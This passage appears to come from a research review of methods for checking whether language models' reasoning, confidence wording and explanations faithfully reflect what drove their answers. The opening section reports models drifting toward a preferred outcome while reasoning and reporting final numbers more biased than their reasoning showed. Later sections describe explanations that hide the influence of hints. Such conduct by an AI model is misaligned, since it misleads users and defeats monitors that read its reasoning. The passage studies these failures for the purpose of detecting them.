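A model that reasons before answering may consider several numbers, so checking only the final one can miss how the model arrived at it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They asked for the most accurate estimate possible, but added that the user had a bet with a friend, under which a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. In half the prompts, the causes were swapped.

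The threshold was the model's own median answer when the prompt didn't mention a bet. A model that ignored the bet should therefore land on the good side about half the time. If *p* is the share of answers on the good side, averaged over the two versions of the bet, then

bias = 2(*p* − 0.5).

This score is 0 for a model whose answers are unaffected by the bet and 1 for one whose answers always favour the good cause. It was about 0.8 for the most biased models, which means roughly 90% of their answers favoured the good cause.

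To track the model's estimates through its reasoning, the researchers had GPT-5.5 list, in order, every number the model could have given as its answer at that point. They told GPT-5.5 to skip ranges, intermediate figures such as the number of giraffes, and numbers the model had calculated only to see what the result would be. They then calculated the bias separately for the first estimate, the last estimate and the final answer.

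For every model, the last estimate was more biased than the first. In one example, which involved estimating the number of giraffe spots, an answer below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, mostly by reducing the number of spots per giraffe from 450 to 300. The final answer matches the last calculation, 300 spots on each of 120,000 giraffes, so a check that compared only those two would find nothing wrong.

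Most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side 92% of the time when it started there and 48% of the time when it started on the bad side.

Claude Opus 4.7, at two of its reasoning settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave final answers that were more biased than the last estimate in their reasoning. Taken at face value, this means these models reached one number and then reported another that was more favorable to the good cause.

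The extraction method could also produce this result. Betley and colleagues mostly had only summaries of these models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out the last estimate. They also instructed GPT-5.5 to omit any number it was unsure about. Bias tends to grow during the reasoning, so if the true last estimate is missing, the last recorded one will tend to be less biased than the true one. Repeating the comparison on the full reasoning would show how much of the difference remains.

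### What number does "likely" stand for?

"The bill is likely to pass" expresses a vague probability; it doesn't argue for a higher or lower one. To compare it with a stated percentage, a program needs a hedge dictionary, which gives a number or range for each hedge (a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is).

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, made one from a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret such words. These are its five highest entries:

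| Hedge | Probability |
|---|---|
| Possible | Above 40%, up to 55% |
| Likely | Above 55%, up to 70% |
| Quite likely | Above 70%, up to 80% |
| Very likely | Above 80%, up to 90% |
| Certain | Above 90% |

The dictionary doesn't include "probably" or "might", so someone has to decide how to classify them. A simple program could treat "probably" as "likely" and "might" as "possible". Eikema and colleagues instead had GPT-5 read each answer and judge how certain it sounded. They also labelled 100 answers by hand, and their labels had a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5's.

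If *D* is how certain a claim sounds and *C* is the model's confidence in it, both between 0 and 1, the score for the claim is

1 − |*D* − *C*|.

Eikema and colleagues estimated *C* by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers that did not contradict the claim. One can check a number the model has stated by using it as *C*.

Suppose a model writes "The bill is likely to pass" and gives a probability of 55%, 70% or 95%. The last column sets *D* to 62.5%, the middle of the range for "likely".

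| Stated probability | Cut-off at 50% | Cut-off at 60% | Range of 55% to 70% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Agrees | Conflicts | At the lower limit | 0.925 |
| 70% | Agrees | Agrees | At the upper limit | 0.925 |
| 95% | Agrees | Agrees | 25 points too high | 0.675 |

A cut-off at 50%, which treats "likely" as a word for "up", accepts 55%, 70% and 95%. Raising it to 60% rejects 55%, which is a reasonable number for "likely", and still accepts 95%. Any cut-off that accepts 70% must also accept 95%, so the rule needs an upper limit as well.

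The limits shouldn't be too strict. Read literally, the dictionary counts 55% as "possible" and 56% as "likely", and many models tend to report multiples of five. A tolerance of a few points on either side would avoid most of the false alarms this causes. It also makes sense to count understatement separately from contradiction, because calling an event with a 95% chance "likely" is true but would give most readers too low an impression of the chance.

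Without special training, models do poorly on this kind of measure. Eikema and colleagues averaged the scores across levels of confidence so a model couldn't do well just by sounding certain about everything. An average of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. Three small models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

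### How much readers disagree

Before 2025, researchers who turned hedges into numbers often relied on a list of only 18 phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four language models write answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence, then sampled 10,000 sentences. Five people rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded.

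The researchers then removed ratings they considered unreliable. They first identified careful raters, who always gave a 0 to sentences that refused to answer. For each level of confidence, they calculated the average and standard deviation of these raters' scores, then discarded any rater's scores that were more than one standard deviation from the average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The final dataset contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Only 64 of these sentences express high confidence.

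This filter must have removed many careless ratings, but it also removed honest disagreement. Even if all the raters had been careful, about a third of their scores would have been outside the limits, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. The dataset therefore makes readers look more unanimous than they are. Tao and colleagues recognise that an average can be misleading, and note that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple".

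They also trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. Part of this advantage may come from training on ratings by the same group of people, which would have taught the small model how those people used the scale.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people to give a lower and an upper limit for each sentence rather than a single number. In each of seven languages, 7 to 10 people rated 80 sentences. The average range was 23 points wide in English, 22 in Italian and 29 in Hindi, while the dictionary's range for "likely" is only 15 points wide. A 23-point range with the same midpoint would run from about 51% to 74%, which includes 55% and 70% but excludes 95%.

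Readers' numbers also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the least confident sentences than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most confident ones. Terranova and colleagues attribute this to differences of language and culture. But GPT-5 mini wrote the sentences separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the sentences rather than how people read them. Either way, translating an English hedge dictionary word for word would be risky.

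The same study compared four measures of a model's confidence. Two were internal: the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, and how often it repeated the same answer. The other two were percentages and hedges that the model wrote. The researchers checked calibration, which is good if, for example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the internal probabilities of 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters were best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, hedges and percentages. Some of the confidence levels the models expressed were below 25%, which is the lowest probability that the most likely of four options can have.

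The percentages and hedges came from separate prompts, so these results don't show how often the two conflict in one answer. They do suggest that when the two conflict, the percentage isn't always the better guide to what the model knows. Tao and colleagues' results for larger models were mixed. On one set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 20 points when prompted to hedge and 49 points when prompted for percentages. For GPT-5, the figures were 47 and 43.

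### Several hedges in one sentence

A dictionary that works word by word has trouble with sentences like "I'm certain that the bill might pass". Averaging the values for "certain" and "might" would suggest that the bill will probably pass, but the speaker is certain only that it could. In "It will probably pass, but I wouldn't bet on it", the dictionary detects "probably" but not the doubt in the second half.

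Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore score the whole statement. They also keep the disagreement between readers by describing their interpretations with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β. The average interpretation is

*m* = α / (α + β),

and the sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more. The standard deviation of their interpretations is

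√(*m*(1 − *m*) / (α + β + 1)).

This makes it possible to adjust a mismatch for how much readers disagree. Suppose the average reader takes "likely" to mean 62.5%. If the concentration is 20, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so a stated 95% is about three standard deviations above the average, which is a clear mismatch. If the concentration is 4, the standard deviation is about 22 points, so 95% is only about one and a half standard deviations above the average, and a fair number of readers would see little wrong with it.

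Realistic distributions are hard to get. Yeh and colleagues used three small language models in place of human readers, had each model score every statement three times, and checked the scores against Tao and colleagues' human ratings. But the filter had already removed much of the disagreement from those ratings, so this check can't show whether the models' scores vary as much as people's do.

### Choosing a word for a known number

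In the studies described so far, the model produced a hedge and the researchers had to work out what probability it stood for. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) did the reverse in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models sets of 100 probabilities, each set clustered around a value between 5% and 95%, and presented them as the output of a program that predicts floods or cancer. The models had to describe each set with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

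Their main score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. The next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. The researchers also compared the models' choices with published ranges for the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and most of the others by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly.

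If a model regularly uses "very likely" for a probability of 70%, its answers will not match a hedge dictionary based on human readers, even though it uses the phrase consistently. A separate dictionary for each model would be a fairer test of whether the model contradicts itself. People would still misunderstand its answers, however, so the mismatch with the human dictionary is also worth reporting.

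The models didn't score better when given the central value of each set and a measure of how tightly the probabilities clustered. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words, not working out the numbers.

The models also had to describe how uncertain each prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on this, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", which lowers their scores because the metric penalizes unused phrases. With the logarithmic version of the penalty, a model that used only two of the seven phrases but always put them in the right order would score log 2 / log 7, or 0.36.

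Moderate phrases may have been reasonable, too, because none of these predictions was very uncertain. The formula the researchers used to generate the probabilities gives a standard deviation of only about 1 to 7 points within a set, so a careful person might also have avoided the phrases at the uncertain end of the list. When the researchers scored the phrases against the actual spread of the probabilities, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

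## Changing the input and looking for the cause in the explanation

An experiment can show part of what produced a number, which comparing the number with the text beside it can't do. If a researcher changes one word in the question and the model's answer changes, the researcher knows that the word affected the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it. Matton and colleagues did this by swapping the genders of two candidates for a nursing job, but they had to choose which factor to test. Other researchers insert words at random, thousands of times, and calculate how often the explanations mention the words that affected the answer.

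### The inserted-word test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test. In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit and decides whether the sentence "A tall person in a suit" follows from the description, contradicts it or does neither. The model answers "neither", because not all men are tall. When the researchers change "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction". The new answer is reasonable, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

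The test counts an explanation as unfaithful if the inserted word changed the answer and the new explanation doesn't mention the word. If the answer stays the same, the test is inconclusive.

Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on small models trained in four ways. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a second model they had trained to change the answers. They found an unfaithful explanation for up to 37%, 52% or 59% of the examples, depending on the task.

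These percentages depend partly on how many words the researchers try. The random method tried four words in each of four places, and one unfaithful explanation was enough for the example to count. If each of the 16 insertions had an independent 3% chance of producing one, the method would succeed on

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

of the examples. Random words actually succeeded on 33% to 42% of the common-sense questions. Atanasova and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. The figures are more useful for comparing systems tested in the same way, as in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), which uses 20 insertions per example.

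### Measuring the size of the effect

Siegel and colleagues found two weaknesses in this test. It treats a change in probability from 49% to 51% as important because the answer changes, but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. It also doesn't check whether explanations mention words that had no effect.

Their *correlational counterfactual test*, from 2024, fixes both problems. It has four steps:

1. Insert a word and ask the model again.
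2. Measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved.
3. Search the new explanation for the inserted word.
4. Repeat this for many insertions, and calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word.

If *P*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* before the insertion and *Q*(*x*) the probability after it, the shift is

½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

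which statisticians call the total variation distance. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if all the probability moved to answers that had none before. In one example, a text describes a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to judge the claim that the horses are scrawny. Changing "horses" to "joyous horses" lowered the probability of "neither" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a shift of 0.70. The new explanation mentioned "joyous", so it gave the reader the cause of the change, however odd that cause is.

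In an invented example with six insertions, a model reads, "The council has approved a rail link. A factory will close in March." It gives a 60% probability that more houses will sell this year, so its answer is yes. Because there are only two possible answers, the shift is the change in the probability of yes.

| Inserted word | New probability of yes | Shift | Answer changes? | Explanation mentions the word? |
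|---|---|---|---|---|
| "unfunded" rail link | 25% | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| "large" factory | 42% | 0.18 | Yes | No |
| "fast" rail link | 70% | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| "quietly" approved | 55% | 0.05 | No | No |
| "old" factory | 62% | 0.02 | No | No |
| "local" council | 60% | 0 | No | No |

The original inserted-word test uses only the first two rows. One of the two explanations omits the inserted word, so the model is unfaithful in 50% of the counted cases.

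The correlational test uses all six. Let *m*₁ be the average shift for words that the explanations mention, *m*₀ the average for the others, *s* the standard deviation of all the shifts and *q* the share of words mentioned. The correlation is

(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *m*₁ is 0.225, *m*₀ is 0.0625, *s* is 0.12 and *q* is 1/3, which gives a correlation of 0.64. The explanations therefore tend to mention the words that mattered, even though one explanation left out the large factory.

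The search for the word can go wrong in the same way as a keyword rule. Siegel and colleagues counted a mention if the word appeared anywhere in the explanation, even inside another word. If the explanation for the "old" factory contained the word "sold", the program would count it as a mention of "old". That single error would reduce the correlation from 0.64 to 0.33. The program would also miss a paraphrase such as "nobody has paid for the rail link". Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 examples by hand and found no paraphrases, but they tested small models, and larger ones may reword their input more freely.

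The same method would work for a rating or a forecast, using the change in the number instead of the shift in probability. The researcher would first have to know how much the number varies when the input stays the same, as with the neutral band.

### Explanations that repeat the whole input

Suppose a model explains every answer by copying the entire question. The explanation always contains the inserted word, so it always passes the original test for faithfulness. But a reader learns nothing about how the model decided, because the explanation includes everything that made no difference along with everything that affected the answer.

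A model can't get a high correlation this way. In the housing example, the copied text would mention all six words. Because mentions wouldn't vary, the formula would give 0/0 and the correlation would be undefined, as kappa was for the model that never used a keyword. More generally, if mentions are unrelated to the words' effects, the expected correlation over many insertions is 0.

Copying is a practical problem too. The table shows the 2024 results for the largest Llama 2 model when it gave its answer first.

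| Task | Explanation omits a word that changed the answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Answering common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Choosing which of two sentences violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The explanations for the five-option questions scored best on the original test and worst on the correlation. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they usually contained the inserted word whether or not it had an effect. The model may have been imitating the 20 explanations written by people in its prompt. For these questions, the writers had been asked to justify the right option and reject the wrong ones, which takes more words.

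### A simpler test, and a problem with length

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, an expanded version of their paper on common-sense tasks. They give the range of sizes as 500 million to 72 billion parameters, although their list also includes two models with 110 billion. Seven of the models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are proprietary and have no public size. For each of the three tasks in the table above, they used a model to discard the least natural 95% of insertions, then tested 20,000.

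The correlational test needs the probability of each answer, which companies don't always provide. The researchers therefore proposed a simpler version, the *phi-CCT*, which only asks whether the answer changed. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. In the housing example, the explanations mention one of the two words that changed the answer and one of the four that didn't, so

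phi = (1 × 3 − 1 × 1) / √(2 × 4 × 2 × 4) = 0.25.

This is much lower than 0.64 because it doesn't account for "unfunded" having a far larger effect than "large". Such differences matter less over thousands of insertions. Across all the models, tasks and prompts, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlation, while the 2023 test accounted for 9%. Most insertions either changed the answer or barely moved the probabilities, so the exact size of the shift rarely added much information.

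Both correlations depend heavily on the length of the explanations. Let *h* be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, *f* the share of other words that they mention, and *k* the number of influential words divided by the number of others. Then

phi = √*k* (*h* − *f*) / √((*kh* + *f*)(*k*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *f*)).

Random words seldom change an answer. Only 1.4% of them changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer on the task of choosing between two sentences. When so few words affect the answer, explanations that mention even a modest share of the other words will contain far more irrelevant mentions than relevant ones. The table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation.

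| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Phi if 1.4% of words are influential | Phi if half are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Long | 80% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The short style scores higher in one case and the long style in the other, although the explanations are the same. The result depends on how many of the inserted words mattered, which depends mostly on how the researchers chose them. Qwen scored higher when they asked it for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones.

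Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, *F-AUROC*. They gave each model five versions of the prompt. In four, they asked for very concise, concise, comprehensive or very comprehensive explanations, and in the fifth they didn't specify a length. Each version gives one point on a graph, with *f* on the horizontal axis and *h* on the vertical axis. They added the corners (0, 0), for explanations that mention nothing, and (1, 1), for explanations that mention everything, and drew the tightest outward-curving boundary over the points. F-AUROC is the area under that boundary. A score of 1 means that, for at least one version of the prompt, the explanations mention every influential word and no others, and 0.5 means that they never mention influential words at a higher rate than other words.

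If a model could write in both invented styles, the boundary would run through (0, 0), (0.02, 0.30), (0.30, 0.80) and (1, 1), and the area under it would be 0.79. This area doesn't depend on how common influential words are. A model that always copied the question would reach only the corner (1, 1) and have an area of 0.5.

The measure has a small upward bias. The boundary can't go below the diagonal, so random error can raise an uninformative model's score above 0.5 but can't lower it below 0.5. The risk of this is greatest when few insertions change the answer, because *h* is then calculated from few cases.

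Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely. This is encouraging, but none of the models is newer than early 2025, and the tasks give an accurate model little reason to explain its answer falsely. Siegel and colleagues point out that the results may not hold where a model has an incentive to hide how it decided.

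### What a missing word shows

One of their examples shows how an explanation can fit a model's answer and still leave out what caused it. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 72B a text about an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and asked it to judge the claim that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neither" a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the probability that the claim followed from the text rose to 93.8%, and the new explanation was that sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors".

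Both answers would pass a check for agreement. But the man was sweeping in both versions, so the sweeping alone can't explain why the answer changed. Siegel and colleagues call the second explanation unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "greyish" had such a large effect.

Atanasova and colleagues note that an inserted word may make a model focus on another part of the input, though they expected such cases to be rare and left the matter for later research. If "greyish" made Qwen give more weight to the sweeping, its explanation may have been accurate but incomplete. Even then, a reader who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the same answer without "greyish".

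The tests can also misjudge a word that didn't change the answer. If the news report already said that the rail link had no money, inserting "unfunded" might have no effect. An explanation that mentioned the word would then count against the model, even though lack of funding was the main reason for its answer. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which comes from changing only one word at a time.

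### Three readings of the same reasoning

Researchers can also add a hint and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Young, whose comparison of search patterns with Claude came up earlier, also tried a third method. All three methods read the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, each from a case where one of 12 models had switched to the hinted answer:

| Method | Reasoning that acknowledges the hint |
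|---|---|
| 38 search patterns | 74.4% |
| The patterns, then a vote by three models on texts with no match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 69.7% |

The vote could only add to what the patterns found, so the second figure had to be at least as high as the first. Claude's figure is the lowest because Young asked it a stricter question.

Much of the disagreement doesn't show in the overall rates. The next table compares the second method with Claude. Sycophancy hints give someone's opinion, consistency hints refer to an answer the model supposedly gave before, and metadata hints put the answer in data attached to the question.

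| Type of hint | Both found it | Only patterns and vote | Only Claude | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 0.36 |
| All five types | 6,439 | 2,046 | 722 | 1,069 | 0.28 |

The two methods' overall rates differed by 12.9 percentage points, but the methods disagreed on 2,768 cases, or 27%. Many of these disagreements went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals. For sycophancy hints, almost all the disagreements went the same way, 883 against 2. The methods agreed on 56.5% of all sycophancy-hint cases, and chance alone would give about 53.7%, so kappa was only 0.06.

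The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, including which one appeared most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with patterns and a vote, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth, at 71.9%, to third, at 81.0%. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.67, but with only 12 models the true figure could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.90.

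Young's rates for the patterns alone, broken down by type of hint, may be too high, including the 96.8% for sycophancy given earlier. Weighted by the number of cases, they average about 82%, which doesn't fit the overall rate of 74.4%. The rates broken down by model do fit it. The problem doesn't affect the comparison in the table above.

### Mention and dependence

Young attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and acknowledging dependence on it. A mention is any reference to the hint in the reasoning, while acknowledging dependence means presenting the hint as a reason for the answer.

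In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that a professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The patterns count the hint as acknowledged because the text mentions the professor, but Claude doesn't, because it judges that the model presented its own analysis as the reason.

Young considers both readings defensible, but the experiment supports the stricter one for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so the hint probably changed its answer, yet its explanation presents the answer as the result of an independent analysis. Mentioning the hint is still useful to a person monitoring the model, who can see that the prompt included the professor's opinion and ask the question again without it.

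In one metadata case, Claude was more lenient than the patterns. A model wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". No pattern matched, but Claude took the phrase as an indirect reference to the metadata. That seems a generous reading of a vague remark. Young had no human labels to compare with, so the error rates of all three methods are unknown.

The same distinction applies to inserted words, because a string match detects only whether the explanation mentions a word. It would count "The rail link is unfunded, but that makes no difference" as a mention of "unfunded". A model that mentioned all the influential words and no others, but denied each time that the word mattered, would get a perfect phi-CCT score. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to recognise such denials, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

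An explanation can also mention the right cause but get its effect backwards. In the housing example, "unfunded" lowered the probability of higher sales from 60% to 25%, but an explanation that described the unfunded link as good for sales would still count as mentioning the cause. For numeric answers, a researcher could catch this error by also checking whether the explanation describes the word as raising or lowering the number. This would combine the experiment with a directional rule.

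### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that such tests measure only self-consistency. They point out that a model could use different internal processes to choose an answer and to write an explanation, and the explanation could still match the answer on every input that researchers try. They compare this to a police interview in which a suspect keeps a story straight. A test of the model's internal processes would be more like a lie detector, because it would use signals that are harder to suppress.

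They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and found that the results differed widely. On the task of choosing which of two sentences violates common sense, 86% of the explanations by Llama 2 7B's chat version passed the inserted-word test. Only 19% passed another test by Atanasova and colleagues, which replaces the sensible sentence with the model's explanation and checks that the answer stays the same. For Falcon 7B, 22% passed the inserted-word test and 95% passed the other.

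Some of the differences come from how the tests score a model that ignores changes to its input. On one task, GPT-2's answers hardly changed when a biased hint was added or when its reasoning was cut off. It therefore passed 100% of the test in which the hint should not change the answer, and 0% of the test in which cutting off the reasoning should change it.

This comparison shows that the tests don't all measure the same property. Some of them may still measure part of faithfulness, because a model's explanation could describe one influence accurately and omit another.

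Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, *CC-SHAP*, uses SHAP values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. It then scores how similar the two patterns are, from −1 to 1. It doesn't require editing the question or searching the explanation for words, but it doesn't take into account what the explanation claims, either. For example, "The rail link matters most" and "The rail link is irrelevant" could both depend mainly on the words "rail link". Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures only self-consistency.

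Siegel and colleagues reply that these tests do reveal what a model's process depends on. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One method searched a model's internal activity for signs of whether it "knows" an answer is true, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a reliable assessment may need both kinds of test.

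Parcalabescu and Frank still classed the 2024 test as a self-consistency test, even though it uses the model's probabilities rather than only its final answers. In the 2025 results, leaving out the probabilities hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the dispute does not depend on them.

The two sides disagree less about what individual results mean. Atanasova and colleagues accept that a model could pass their tests and still give unfaithful explanations, and Parcalabescu and Frank say that a pass is always provisional, because another change to the input might expose a mismatch. A failure is more informative. Once a researcher has ruled out random variation and checked that the explanation doesn't mention the cause in different words, a failure shows that something affected the answer and the explanation left it out.

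## Training a model to agree with its own explanation

Once researchers can score how well an answer and its explanation agree, they can train a model to raise the score, as Pan and Wei did with their recommender. The model may learn to report its reasons more accurately, or it may only learn to write explanations that score well. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, trained models this way and then checked whether faithfulness had improved too.

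### Weight of evidence

In Zhao and Daumé's work, models judge whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive, and explain the answer. In one example, GPT-4 cites the review's positive language to defend both "truthful" and "deceptive". A reason that supports both answers equally can't explain why a model chose one of them, so Zhao and Daumé conclude that such an explanation cannot be faithful.

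They measure support by *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight is log 2, or about 0.69. Evidence against the claim has a negative weight, and irrelevant evidence has a weight of 0. The statistician I. J. Good popularised the measure, and *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) applied it to explanations of predictions.

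Let *a* be the model's answer, *ā* the opposite answer, *q* the question and *e* the explanation. The *PEX consistency* of the explanation (short for prediction-explanation) is

*C* = log [*P*(*a* | *q*, *e*) / *P*(*ā* | *q*, *e*)] − log [*P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(*ā* | *q*)].

Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a review is truthful, or odds of 1.5. Adding the model's own explanation to the prompt raises the probability to 90%, or odds of 9. The odds are six times as high, so *C* is log 6, or 1.8. If the probability stayed at 60%, *C* would be 0, and if it fell to 30%, *C* would be −1.25.

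By Bayes' rule, *C* also measures how much more likely the model is to write this explanation for *a* than for *ā*. Zhao and Daumé instead calculate *C* by putting the explanation after the review and reading off the probabilities of the two answers, because the probability of a whole text is hard to estimate and depends on its length. Their method requires access to a model's probabilities, which rules out some commercial models.

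### What a negative score means

Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as inconsistent if its score is below 0. They found that 61.7% of Yi-1.5's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4% of Llama 2's and 85.6% of Mistral's, which they summarise as more than 62%. They count an explanation as consistent if its score is above 2, which means it multiplies the odds by at least 7.4. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had mentioned 2 as Good's rule of thumb, but for choosing which features to display.

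The model sees the review both with and without the explanation, so *C* measures whether adding the explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. An explanation can therefore get a negative score without arguing for the opposite answer. For example, if the model's confidence drops from 99% to 95%, *C* is log(19/99), or −1.65, even though the explanation still fits the answer.

This may have happened often. Zhao and Daumé first trained the models to detect deceptive reviews, which made them accurate and probably confident. Any unfamiliar text after the review could then have made them less sure. The researchers sampled 80 explanations for each review, and Mistral's best one still scored an average of −2.1 for hotels and −2.8 for products. It seems likely that Mistral could write at least one supporting explanation in 80 attempts. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text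 would show how much of the drop in confidence is unrelated to their content.

The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. Zhao and Daumé tried three wordings and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of roughly 0.27 to 0.56 between the resulting scores. Two wordings would therefore put a random pair of explanations in the same order about 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhao and Daumé call this relatively robust, which seems too strong.

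### Training on preferred explanations

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, a preferred one *w* and a rejected one *l*. If *M* gives a text's probability under the original model and *M*′ its probability under the trained one, DPO increases

log [*M*′(*w*) / *M*(*w*)] − log [*M*′(*l*) / *M*(*l*)].

The preferred text therefore becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. For each hotel review, Zhao and Daumé took the preferred explanations from the top 10% of PEX scores and the rejected ones from the bottom 10%. For products, they used the top and bottom 5%.

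Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, depending on the model and the type of review. Zhao and Daumé also report these gains as 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages are misleading for a score that can be negative. A rise from −1 to 2 is 300% and a rise from −10 to −7 is 30%, although both multiply the odds by about 20. Mistral's average for hotels was still below 0 after training.

The researchers scored the new explanations with the original model, so the gains show that the trained model writes explanations that raise the original model's confidence in its answer.

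To test faithfulness separately, they trained a "student" model to imitate the first model, the "teacher", from 10 or 20 examples. The student then predicted the teacher's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations. Faithful explanations should make the teacher easier to imitate. The table gives the students' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Teacher | Reviews | Student saw answers only | Answers and original explanations | Answers and explanations after DPO |
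|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Hotels | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 | Hotels | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5 | Hotels | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral | Products | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 | Products | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5 | Products | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

DPO raised the scores by 1.5 to 9.7 points (the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 9.7%, but the unit should be points). The largest gain is uncertain because Yi's product results varied widely when the student had only 10 examples. With 20 examples, the gain was 5.5 points.

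The 292.3% gain in consistency can't be compared directly with the 9.7-point gain in faithfulness, because the first is a relative change in a logarithmic score with no upper limit and the second is a difference on a scale that ends at 100. Of the three models, Yi had the smallest rise in PEX scores (1.8 to 3.8 points), but its students improved the most on average. Zhao and Daumé attribute Yi's large gain on products to its higher average PEX score. Three models are too few to settle whether that explanation is right, but a larger gain in consistency didn't guarantee a larger gain for the student.

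The student test also has a weakness. The teachers were usually right about which reviews were deceptive, so good general advice on spotting fake reviews would help a student match their answers, even if the teachers had relied on something else.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Zhao and Daumé present consistency as a necessary condition of faithfulness. If they are right, failing the check is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, provided the score is accurate, but passing doesn't show that it is faithful. When GPT-3.5 chose between two nurses, its explanations supported each choice and never mentioned gender, so they could pass the check even if gender influenced the choices.

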